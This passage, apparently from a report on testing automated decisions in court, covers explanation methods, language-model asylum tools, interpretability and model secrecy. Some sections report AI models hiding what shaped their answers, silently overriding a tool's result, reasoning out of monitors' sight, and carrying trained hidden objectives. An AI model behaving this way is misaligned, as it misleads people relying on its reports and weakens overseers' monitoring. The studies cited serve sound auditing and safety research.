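The theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients, both have. The contributions must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate effects, each variable must get its own effect. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if the model could be any reasonably flexible function, any contribution is compatible with any behaviour near the person's file. Suppose an expert uses contributions to judge whether more income would raise or lower a score. Then

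specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the expert's guaranteed success rates for models of each kind. If the expert's rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which more income raises the score, it can be guaranteed right no more than 20% of the time for models in which more income lowers it. Someone who ignored the model and answered "raises" 80% of the time would do equally well.

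This worst-case result does not prove that SHAP is wrong about a particular office's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested how well explanation methods could identify whether raising or lowering a variable would increase the output, and whether the model was sensitive to that variable. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but nobody could have known in advance when they would.

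The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it does not prevent anyone from running the model repeatedly. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs were enough to test whether small changes in ten variables could move the output by more than 1%. The test never gave a false alarm and found more than 90% of sensitive models, as long as the output could not change too abruptly. A computer can do these runs very quickly for an ordinary risk score, although the number needed rises steeply as the expert changes more variables together.

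### Can anyone certify an explanation?

Shanklin and colleagues put eight existing tests of faithfulness into a common form and showed that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose, for example, that the office's explanation for the applicant who was born abroad and moved names only the move. If an expert deletes the move from the file, the 10 points disappear, so the explanation passes a deletion test. If the expert instead keeps the move and replaces everything else with the facts of a baseline applicant born in the country, the 10 points also disappear, so the explanation fails a test of whether the move alone is enough to produce the result.

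Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what the explanation claims. "You were selected because you moved" could mean that the applicant would not have been checked otherwise, or that everyone who moves is checked. A party should state which claim it is making so that the expert can choose the matching test.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts what happens when somebody alters the input, and if the model has learned to handle altered inputs of that kind. A court would learn little from deleting a household's income, for example, if every file in the training data contained one.

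Other researchers are trying to attach guarantees to explanations of image classifiers. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lets the user set how reliably the selected parts of an image must reproduce the model's prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels in an explanation and tests them by deleting them. Deleting the pixels certified for Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, reduced the model's confidence less than deleting those certified for the other methods, so a certificate alone does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model.

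According to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026), certification of explanations "barely exists". The paper proposes a certificate that guarantees a minimum level of faithfulness, but the guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ too much from those used to calibrate it, as they easily could after a change in benefit rules. The certificate also guarantees faithfulness only on the test its designers chose, so it doesn't settle which claim to test.

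SHAP's explanations can still fail to match the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered those features to measure their real effects. In a simple linear setting, SHAP's ranking had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects, and SHAP gave almost no information about their direction. For a benefits score built from decision trees, the SHAP calculation is exact, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from choices that an expert can disclose and vary.

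### A procedure for an expert witness

The expert needs to be able to run the version of the model that made the decision. With that access, five steps are enough for most disputes.

1. **State what the explanation describes.** The report should name the model version, the output, the method and its settings, the baseline and the treatment of correlated variables. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist and complete it for an invented credit model in one paragraph. Their example specifies 1,000 reference records and warns that income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated.
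2. **Rerun the method with other settings.** The expert should try several defensible baselines, different random numbers and, for LIME, a wider and a narrower neighbourhood. If the result changes when only the random numbers change, the sample was too small.
3. **Change the cited facts and measure the effect.** For one person, the expert corrects the disputed entry in the real file, along with any entries that depend on it, and reruns the model. To test the method as a whole, the expert takes a few hundred files and replaces the three variables the method ranks highest with values from similar files, then does the same with three variables chosen at random. If the score changes by 21 points on average in the first case and 4 in the second, the method has identified variables that matter. If it changes by 6 and 5, the ranking is nearly worthless.
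4. **Compare the result with a second method.** The second method should use the same output and, where it needs one, the same baseline. The expert should compare the order and direction of the contributions, because the sizes are on different scales. A second method also offers some protection against manipulation, since the models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.
5. **Report the whole range.** This includes results that hurt the side paying the expert.

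Unlike an ablation, the third step does not involve retraining, because the court wants to know what the existing model did with a variable.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its points table with a neural network, which gives J. Berg's supposed household the same score of 74. The limit is still 70. An expert might report these invented results:

| Test | Second adult | Wages | Recent move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
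| SHAP, compared with all households (average score 25) | 28 | 18 | 3 |
| SHAP, compared with households just below the limit (average 66) | 11 | −4 | 1 |
| Fall in the score after changing only this fact | 24 | 14 | 1 |

The second adult's contribution ranges from 11 to 28 points, but it is the largest in both comparisons, and removing the entry lowers the score to 50. The expert can say with confidence that this entry decided the outcome. The wages are harder to interpret because they raise the score compared with all households but lower it compared with households near the limit. Yet correcting them would also have brought the score below 70. If the office had reported only the second row, the household might have concluded that its wages were irrelevant.

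Even a faithful explanation answers only some of the questions in a proportionality review.

| Method | What it helps to answer | What it cannot answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Fair balance: which facts affect this person's score close to its present value | Suitability: whether high scores find more errors than chance |
| SHAP | Suitability: whether the model leans on a data leak or a suspicious proxy | Necessity: whether a model without that variable would do as well |
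| Counterfactual search | Fair balance: whether a disputed fact could have changed the outcome | Necessity: whether another method of selection would intrude less |
| Changing facts in real files | Fair balance: whether the model treats otherwise identical people differently | Suitability: whether the difference reflects real differences in error rates |

Changing the nationality in a file can miss discrimination that works through a proxy such as postcode, because the postcode stays the same. To detect that discrimination, the court needs error rates by group.

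### Do interpretable models avoid the problem?

The interpretable models that Rudin recommends remove much of the difficulty, because nobody has to estimate each factor's contribution. If the model is a points table, anyone who has the table can find a false contribution by checking the arithmetic. If the model contains the rule "born abroad and moved in the past year: 10 points", the office can quote it to show the court that the points depend on both conditions, without dividing the points between them.

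Even then, the office must choose a baseline for comparison. Suppose a model adds half a point for each year of age. A 40-year-old gets 20 points for age if the office counts from zero, but −5 if it compares them with an average applicant aged 50. Both figures are correct, so the office could tell the same person either that their age raised their score or that it lowered it. It should state the weight and the baseline.

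A model with 200 variables can be open to inspection and still be too long for anyone to understand. Correlated inputs make the model harder to interpret, because each weight depends on which other variables the model contains. If rent and income rise together, the software may give rent a large positive weight and income a large negative one that nearly cancel out. Either weight is misleading when read alone. Grouping related variables can help, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason: separate contributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, while contributions for whole groups can succeed. The office might report one figure for rent and income together.

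An office can also choose among many readable models with about the same accuracy, and may prefer one that uses a neighbourhood variable in place of nationality. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to resist manipulation better than explanations added afterwards, but they knew of no research that had tested such models where the parties have opposing interests.

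## Decisions made with large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. An official can give it a 60-page interview and ask for a summary, a category or a draft decision. Every phrase in the interview can affect the answer, so the model has no list of variables like the one an expert starts from when testing a risk score.

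### Asylum summaries and cancelled grants

Britain's Home Office uses two tools based on large language models in asylum cases. One summarises applicants' interview transcripts, and the other answers caseworkers' questions using policy documents on each country. EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* describes two small pilots between May and December 2024. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the policy tool was in full use from July 2025 and the summary tool from April 2026. The campaign group objects that both tools write new text instead of retrieving existing passages, so they can leave out facts that matter to a claim. It also reports that the Home Office admitted not following the principles of the government's AI Playbook. No court appears to have ruled on either tool yet.

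The minister Alex Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim, as Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records. But a caseworker who reads the summary instead of the transcript knows only the facts the summary includes. If it omits a threat against the applicant's brother, that omission may decide the claim.

Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used ChatGPT more crudely, to pick out humanities grants that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion, and then had them cancelled. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) reports that a federal judge reversed the cancellations on 7 May 2026 and barred the government from reallocating the money, more than $100 million. The judge found viewpoint discrimination and a breach of equal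 protection, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process* reports that she also found that DOGE had no authority over the grants and had overridden the agency's own leaders.

In the case over DOGE's cuts to humanities grants, the judge found that staff never told ChatGPT what they meant by diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. She did not apply a proportionality test, but under one the cuts would be hard to defend at the suitability step, because without a definition nobody can check whether the selection served its aim. The evidence came from questioning two staff members under oath, without anyone having to inspect the model. A party challenging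 a decision made with a language model should therefore ask first for the prompt, the instructions the authority gave the model.

### Answers and versions that change

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same transcript can therefore produce different summaries. Suppose the summary omits the threat against the brother in one run out of five. If the Home Office reruns the file once for the court, it has an 80% chance of getting a summary that includes the threat. Sixty reruns without an omission would be much better evidence that omissions are rare, because if the tool omitted the threat in 5% of runs or more, that result would happen less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

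An authority can remove most of the variation by setting the program to choose the likeliest word every time, but some remains because servers can round the calculations slightly differently. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a small experiment with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number, but the background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The result depended on small details of the wording and the numerical calculation, and it did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public interface. An expert who tests a tool through such an interface may therefore see different behaviour from the version the caseworkers used.

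Suppliers also replace their models. In January, Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) named GPT-4 as the model behind the asylum summaries, while the group's June briefing names GPT-4o. The difference may only reflect imprecise naming, but an applicant cannot tell whether the model changed. Once a supplier withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can rerun a disputed case on it.

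The authority's contract should therefore specify a dated version of the model and require notice before any change. The authority should keep every prompt, setting and output, and run the same test files through each new version before caseworkers get it. If it uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can archive the version itself. These records matter most for showing that a decision had a legal basis. EU judges have required that the criteria for screening air passengers be fixed in advance, and an authority that cannot name the version it used can hardly show which criteria it applied.

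### Reasons written on request

A language model will produce a fluent explanation of any of its answers on request. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, known as a **chain of thought**, before they answer. Both are output from the same model and can leave out what changed the answer, so they may not give the model's actual reasons.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is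 not evidence that an explanation is complete.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. The model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an authority that stores only the final answer loses most of them. The rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

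Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, though less often in reasoning models than in other models.

If a model's chain of thought often omits what influenced the result, a court can infer little from the absence of a mention. Suppose that an applicant's religion changed the result in 10 of 100 files, and that the chain of thought mentions this influence in 25% of those cases and never mentions it falsely. On average, 97.5 files will contain no such mention, and religion will have changed the result in 7.5 of them. The absence of a mention therefore lowers the probability that religion mattered only from 10% to 7.7%. With a model that mentions the influence 90% of the time, the probability would fall to 1.1%. But a court can't assume that a rate measured with exam hints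 holds for religion.

The written reasoning of newer models may reveal less about how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The update also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

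A model's stated reasoning can help a claimant at the fair balance step if it includes a statement that counts against the decision, for example that an accent made the applicant less credible. The absence of such a statement does not help the state much. Stated reasoning also does not satisfy the European duty to explain the procedure "actually applied" unless testing confirms that the stated reason changed the outcome.

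### Running the same file with one fact changed

The test that requires the least trust in the model is to change one fact in a file and run the model on it again. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on job applications. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked models whether to invite the applicant for an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

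In a simple version of the test, four open-weight models showed racial gaps of 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, so an auditor who checked only for discrimination against Black applicants or women would have missed them.

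Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the applicant's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases, so it did not reveal their effect on the decision.

A supplier's clean result on a standard benchmark is weak evidence about an authority's own tool, so the expert has to test that tool with the authority's exact prompt, settings and model version, on files like those the authority handles.

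The expert must also separate the effect of the changed fact from random variation. Say an authority uses a language model to sort 1,000 applications into "urgent" and "normal", and an expert runs each one with a man's name and with a woman's. In 60 files only the man's version is urgent, and in 20 only the woman's. Random variation alone would produce flips too, but about equally many in each direction. The evidence of bias is the imbalance:

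gap = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4.0 percentage points

standard error = √(60 + 20 − 40² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 5.7 points, so chance is a poor explanation. If the same 80 flips had split 42 to 38, the expert would have had no evidence of bias.

Asylum summaries are harder to test. Nationality can properly affect a claim, because the danger depends on the country, so the expert has to vary something that should not matter, such as how fluent the interpreter's English is. The output is also text rather than a yes or no, so one solution is to insert an important fact into 200 transcripts and count how many summaries keep it. If 190 keep it when the interpreter is fluent and 170 when the interpreter is halting, the tool omits the fact three times as often for applicants with the weaker interpreter.

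These tests can support more steps of proportionality review than any other evidence available today. The difference between 190 and 170 is relevant to fair balance. The overall share of facts lost is relevant to suitability, since a summary that loses facts is a poor aid to correct decisions. For necessity, the expert can run an alternative on the same transcripts, such as a search tool that returns the applicant's own words with page numbers. Anyone who can run the authority's tool can do this without seeing the model's parameters.

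As with risk scores, a test that changes only one fact can miss a proxy. Karvonen and Marks also removed applicants' names and added their membership of a university's alumni network. Models then favoured applicants from historically Black universities over applicants from comparable, mostly white ones.

### Looking inside the model

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers interpret these numbers in three main ways.

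**Sparse features** break a list of activations *h* down into a few recognisable parts. A second, smaller network learns a large dictionary of patterns *dᵢ* so that

*h* ≈ Σ *aᵢdᵢ*

with almost all of the weights *aᵢ* equal to zero. Researchers label each pattern by looking at the texts in which its weight is high. One might respond to numbers ending in 91, another to legal language.

**Circuit tracing** estimates how strongly each feature affects later features and the final answer. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from input to output.

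**Translation into text** is the newest of the three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe a list of activations in words, and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt activations, so a description scores well if it contains the information needed to rebuild them. In their models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

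The researchers used all three methods on a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91", active since the model processed the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. A caseworker would have believed that the figure came from the tool. The equivalent in a benefits case would be a model that reports its own estimate of a claimant's income instead of the income in the register.

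The translations also contain invented details. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a translation might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specifics, and claims that recur over several words more reliable than claims that appear once. They recommend using the translations to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by other means. The method also takes a lot of computation and becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 words or word parts, which a long asylum interview can exceed.

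Lindsey, who leads this kind of research at Anthropic, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is shifting to work that benefits safety sooner. Anthropic now uses text translations as the basis for monitors on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind. False alarms from a monitor are tolerable if someone checks them, but a judge may have little other evidence. For now, internal study is not enough on its own for any step of the proportionality test. It can support fair balance indirectly, by helping the expert choose which facts to change.

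### Could these tools detect the use of a protected attribute?

Optimists have a good argument that an internal tool might find that a model relied on race even if neither the file nor the written reasoning mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their translations reveal a user's sex when the model can infer it. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the translations showed that it had represented the writer as a native Russian speaker well before it switched languages. The researchers later found faulty training data that explained the error.

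Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are readable without a separate dictionary. Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

However, finding an attribute inside a model does not prove that it affected the decision. A model has to represent an applicant's sex just to write "she" in a summary. To show that the model used the attribute in its decision, the expert has to change the internal pattern that represents it and see whether the decision changes.

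Karvonen and Marks have shown how. They averaged a model's activations over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and took the (rescaled) difference as a direction *u*. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

*v′* = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

The term ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activations lie towards one group or the other. The researchers did the same for sex. The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It also shrank the gap between the universities, although the direction came from a separate set of artificial texts. This is fairly strong evidence that the models had inferred race from the university, a proxy that a change of name misses.

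Karvonen and Marks designed the edit to remove bias, not to prove it in court. Before a judge relied on it as proof, the expert would have to rule out false discoveries. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have random parameters and so have learned nothing. The expert should therefore also run the method on such a network and compare the edit with random edits of the same size. If random edits flip as many decisions, the result does not show whether race affected the decisions.

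The court would also need error rates from a blind trial like the one in Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives*. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to find it without knowing what it was. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) reports that the team with only ordinary access to the model failed. Another team succeeded without using sparse features. It wrote the opening words of the model's answer as a private note about what not to mention, then let the model continue.

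A test of a method for detecting discrimination could use 40 versions of a model, 20 of them trained to give women lower scores. If an examiner identified 18 of the 20 biased versions and wrongly flagged one of the others, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from 68% to 99%, and the true rate of false positives could be as high as 25%, because the sample is so small. The test would have to be several times larger to narrow these ranges. It would also have to include biases that arose by accident in ordinary training, since a bias planted on purpose may be easier to find.

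## Verifying a model that its owner wants to keep secret

Most of the tests a court needs require someone outside the office to run the model, and some also require its parameters. The office or its supplier may refuse access. They usually say that the model is a trade secret, or that people who knew how it worked would change their data to escape a check.

A judge can apply the proportionality test to a refusal to disclose a model. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, applies it to restrictions on the GDPR right to learn the logic of an automated decision. States may restrict that right in the public interest only if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. On this view, the public body has to prove that disclosure would cause harm, that a milder restriction such as a confidentiality agreement would not prevent it, and that the harm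 outweighs what the person loses.

### Which inputs can people game?

People can game a score only by changing its inputs, and many inputs are hard to change. Nobody can become older to avoid a check, and hardly anybody would have another child for that reason. The benefits office could sort its variables like this:

| Input | Can a household change it cheaply? | Does secrecy protect the score? |
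| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | No | No |
| Children in the population register | No | Hardly |
| Wages in the tax register | Only by earning less or taking cash | A little |
| Gap between declared and registered wages | Yes, by declaring the right amount | No, because the office wants this change |
| Questions left blank on the form | Yes, by writing something plausible | Yes |
| Number of calls to the office | Yes | Yes |

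Gaming does harm only if the score falls while the overpayment remains. A household that learns about the wage comparison and then declares its wages correctly has done what the law requires.

An ablation can put a rough upper limit on the harm from disclosure. Suppose the model finds 3,000 errors in 10,000 checks, and 2,920 after the office retrains it without the two inputs that people could manipulate. Even if everybody learned to manipulate those two, the office could drop them and, in the long run, find only about 80 fewer errors per 10,000 checks. The loss could be larger until the office notices the manipulation, and the estimate fails if people can also manipulate inputs that the office thought were safe. But a loss of 80 errors would rarely justify hiding all 50 variables. The office could withhold the weights of the two vulnerable inputs and publish the rest, or choose more of its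 checks at random, since people can't manipulate random selection.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for some other systems. Warthon gives the example of protesters who learn which masks or make-up confuse facial recognition. The argument was weaker for SyRI because its data included fines and pensions, which people cannot easily alter. Warthon also warns that officials may want secrecy to hide a badly designed system, and wants them to show that they have dealt with possible flaws.

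### What exactly is the trade secret?

Owners often claim secrecy for information that a competitor could not use. A supplier may have a real commercial interest in its software, but a rival would learn almost nothing about how to build the product from a table of error rates by sex and age. The same is usually true of the list of variables, most of which come from the office's own registers. A judge should therefore ask the supplier to identify each item it wants to keep secret and explain how disclosing it would cause a loss.

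A model's owner can show it to an expert under a confidentiality agreement without losing trade secret protection, because the law requires only reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and such an agreement is one of them. Copyright is the other common objection, but it mainly restricts copying and reuse.

Some models are also less secret than their owners think. If a score is a weighted sum of 50 variables, anyone who can submit files and see exact scores can work out every weight with 51 queries. They submit a starting file, then 50 copies of it, each with a different variable raised by one unit. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial online services using similar methods.

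In other cases the office cannot disclose the model because it never obtained the details. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not learn how a program had calculated a rent subsidy because the outside company that owned the program claimed intellectual property. Warthon points out that large suppliers often offer public bodies take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and he would prefer a law that binds suppliers directly. Until such a law exists, the missing information should count against the office, because it chose the supplier.

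### Written warnings in Wisconsin

The best-known ruling in favour of secrecy is *State v. Loomis* (2016), from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two offences after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. His sentencing report contained COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and he received six years in prison. The supplier, Northpointe, treated the way COMPAS weighs its inputs as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking the scores' accuracy, and that using them violated due process.

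The court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score. It also relied on the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, it held that a score may not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that reports containing one must carry written warnings. Among other things, judges must be told that the supplier has kept the weighting secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate minority offenders as higher risk too often.

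If COMPAS overstates the risk for a certain group, a sentencing judge needs to know by how much, but the warnings don't include a figure. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, yet it had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

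*Loomis* is a due process case. Under proportionality review, the state would have to prove that the score served its purpose, and a warning that nobody has validated the tool is close to an admission that the state cannot prove this.

### Source code in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) reached nearly the opposite result in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*. The case concerned BOSCO, a government program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills because of low income or other hardship. An energy company enters the applicant's data, and BOSCO reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, normally without giving reasons for a refusal.

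Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, requested BOSCO's documents and source code in 2018. It said it had found that the program wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to hand over the specification and test results but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists a functional analysis and a set of use cases that the ministry produced in response. Two lower courts also refused access to the code.

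The Supreme Court ordered the state to give Civio the program's code. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright, but gave this little weight because the state had created the program for a public task and not to compete in a market. They suggested ways to limit any remaining risk, such as banning Civio from passing on the code or making it promise in writing to keep the code confidential.

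The state also argued that attackers could use the code to find security holes and reach tax or disability records. Its experts had said that disclosure makes any program's vulnerabilities more serious. The court replied that a risk common to every program cannot justify secrecy by itself, because then no code would be open to inspection. It noted that outside scrutiny can also reveal holes early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 tracing app. The transparency law required the lower courts to weigh the security risk against the public interest in disclosure, but they had never done so.

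The most useful part of the ruling for other claimants is the Tribunal Supremo's holding that a functional explanation was not sufficient documentation, because only the algorithm itself lets someone check exactly whether the program follows the law. An error in such a program recurs in every similar case.

BOSCO was an easier case than a risk score. Its criteria come from published law, so the state could hardly argue that they must stay secret. Its code also fully describes how it works because the program applies fixed rules, whereas a trained model's code may only load a separate file of parameters. A claimant who relies on BOSCO to examine a trained model should therefore ask for both the code and the parameters. The judges also gave weight to the absence of an independent authority supervising such programs. A state that has since set one up may argue that inspection by that authority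 is enough.

### Independent oversight in Slovakia

Slovakia's Constitutional Court preferred outside supervision to relying on individual complaints. Its eKasa ruling of late 2021 concerned a law requiring shops to send every receipt to a tax authority database in real time. The authority combined the receipts with other data to rate businesses by their risk of breaking tax rules, a use the law did not mention. Jancat describes a related Slovak tool, AIS-R, that uses machine learning to assess the risk of VAT fraud.

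According to husovec.eu's *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, which summarises and translates the ruling, the judges did not know how the rating worked. They did not need to, because the rating had no legal basis and so failed at the start of the test. The judges then told parliament what a lawful system would require.

At paragraph 135 they rejected the usual objections that intellectual property, trade secrets and system security justify denying effective access to the necessary information, because a state could otherwise remove people's rights simply by hiring a supplier. At paragraphs 136 and 137 they required independent control before and after an authority starts using a system, for example through audits, statistics and reviews of sample decisions. The more complex the system, the more thorough this control must be. They thought it wrong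 to expect individuals to keep correcting the state's systematic errors through their own cases. As a last resort, a court or authority must be able to order the state to stop using the system (paragraph 139).

This approach allows a model to stay partly confidential, since a supervisor can inspect it without publishing it. EU data protection law allows something similar. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company gives the alleged secret to the authority or court, which then balances the competing interests. The Court of Justice also held that national law cannot exclude access in every case involving a trade secret.

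### Query access and full access

A court that accepts some secrecy still has to decide what its expert may do with the model.

| Access | What the expert can do | What the expert may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Submit files, change one fact, compare scores across groups | Rules that few files trigger |
| Full access to code and parameters | Read the rules, search for unusual behaviour, study internal patterns | Bad labels and rejected alternatives |
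| Records around the model | Examine training data, design choices and earlier tests | Differences between the documents and the model's behaviour |

Suppose a model adds 20 points for a combination of facts that occurs in one file out of 10,000. An expert who submits 1,000 random files has less than a 10% chance of including one such file. If the model is a decision tree and the expert has full access to it, the expert can find the rule by reading the branches. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor with the parameters can search for failures much more efficiently. They also wanted auditors to see documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

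That argument is convincing for an auditor looking for any possible fault, but a court often has a narrower question. If a family believes that its postcode raised its score, a few queries will show whether it did. An expert who has files with known outcomes can also use queries to measure error rates by group. The records around the model matter most for necessity, since neither queries nor parameters show which alternatives the office rejected.

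A confidential inspection can give the expert all three kinds of access. The court appoints an independent expert, who signs a confidentiality agreement, works at the office or the supplier on a computer without an internet connection, and takes away only results. Both parties propose tests beforehand. The expert then writes a public report, with any real secrets in a sealed annex.

The order should state what the expert must be able to do, such as recalculate any score from the original inputs, which the Houston teachers' expert could not do. Cobbe and colleagues describe "strategic opacity", in which an organisation deliberately presents information in an inaccessible way. An order only for "all documents" makes this easy, because the supplier can comply by delivering thousands of unsorted files.

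### Has the expert seen the right model?

An office could pass an audit by giving the expert a different model from the one it uses, or by using a system that behaves differently when audited. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A scoring system could similarly detect an auditor's account, or the artificial files that explanation software uses to test a model. The expert may also get the wrong model by mistake, for instance if a technician supplies the latest version when the office used an older one in the case.

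A **hash** helps to prevent the office from substituting a different model for inspection. A program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If the office deposits the hash of its model with a court or regulator before using it, an expert can later check whether the file supplied for inspection is the same one.

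The hash of a very simple model can give away the model itself. If a points table has five weights, each a whole number from 0 to 30, there are only 31⁵, or about 29 million, possible tables, and a computer can hash them all within minutes. The office should therefore add a long random number *r* to the model *m* and publish

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

where *H* is the hash function. This is a **commitment**. It hides the model, and the office can later reveal *m* and *r* to an expert to show that it has not changed anything.

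A commitment proves that a certain file existed on a certain date, but not that the office used it for a particular decision. To prove that, the office needs to log the commitment, the inputs, the threshold, the score and the official's action at the time of each decision. The inputs need to be logged because the registers they come from may change later. The settings and the code that prepares the data need their own hashes, since a different threshold can reverse a decision without any change to the model.

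An office can make later edits to its log detectable by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would then alter every hash after it, which someone outside the office can detect if they regularly receive the latest hash. The office could still write a false entry in the first place. More often, it will have no log because nobody thought to keep one, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity".

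The expert can check the log against the letters that people received, which the office does not control. Suppose the office shows the expert a model that would have decided 2% of cases differently from the real one. If the claimant's lawyers collect 150 letters at random and the expert reruns those files, the chance of finding no mismatch is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the letters state exact scores, far fewer may be enough, because even a small change in the weights will alter most scores. The office has to explain any mismatch, but a mismatch does not prove fraud, since the office may have corrected a register after sending the letter.

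If the letters contain no scores, the expert can compare totals. If the office flagged 5% of files last year and the supplied model flags 3.1% of the same files at the same threshold, something differs between the supplied model and the process the office used. A supervisory authority can also place test files among real applications without telling the staff who handle them. It would be risky for claimants to do this themselves, because submitting an invented application could be an offence.

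### Proving a result without showing the model

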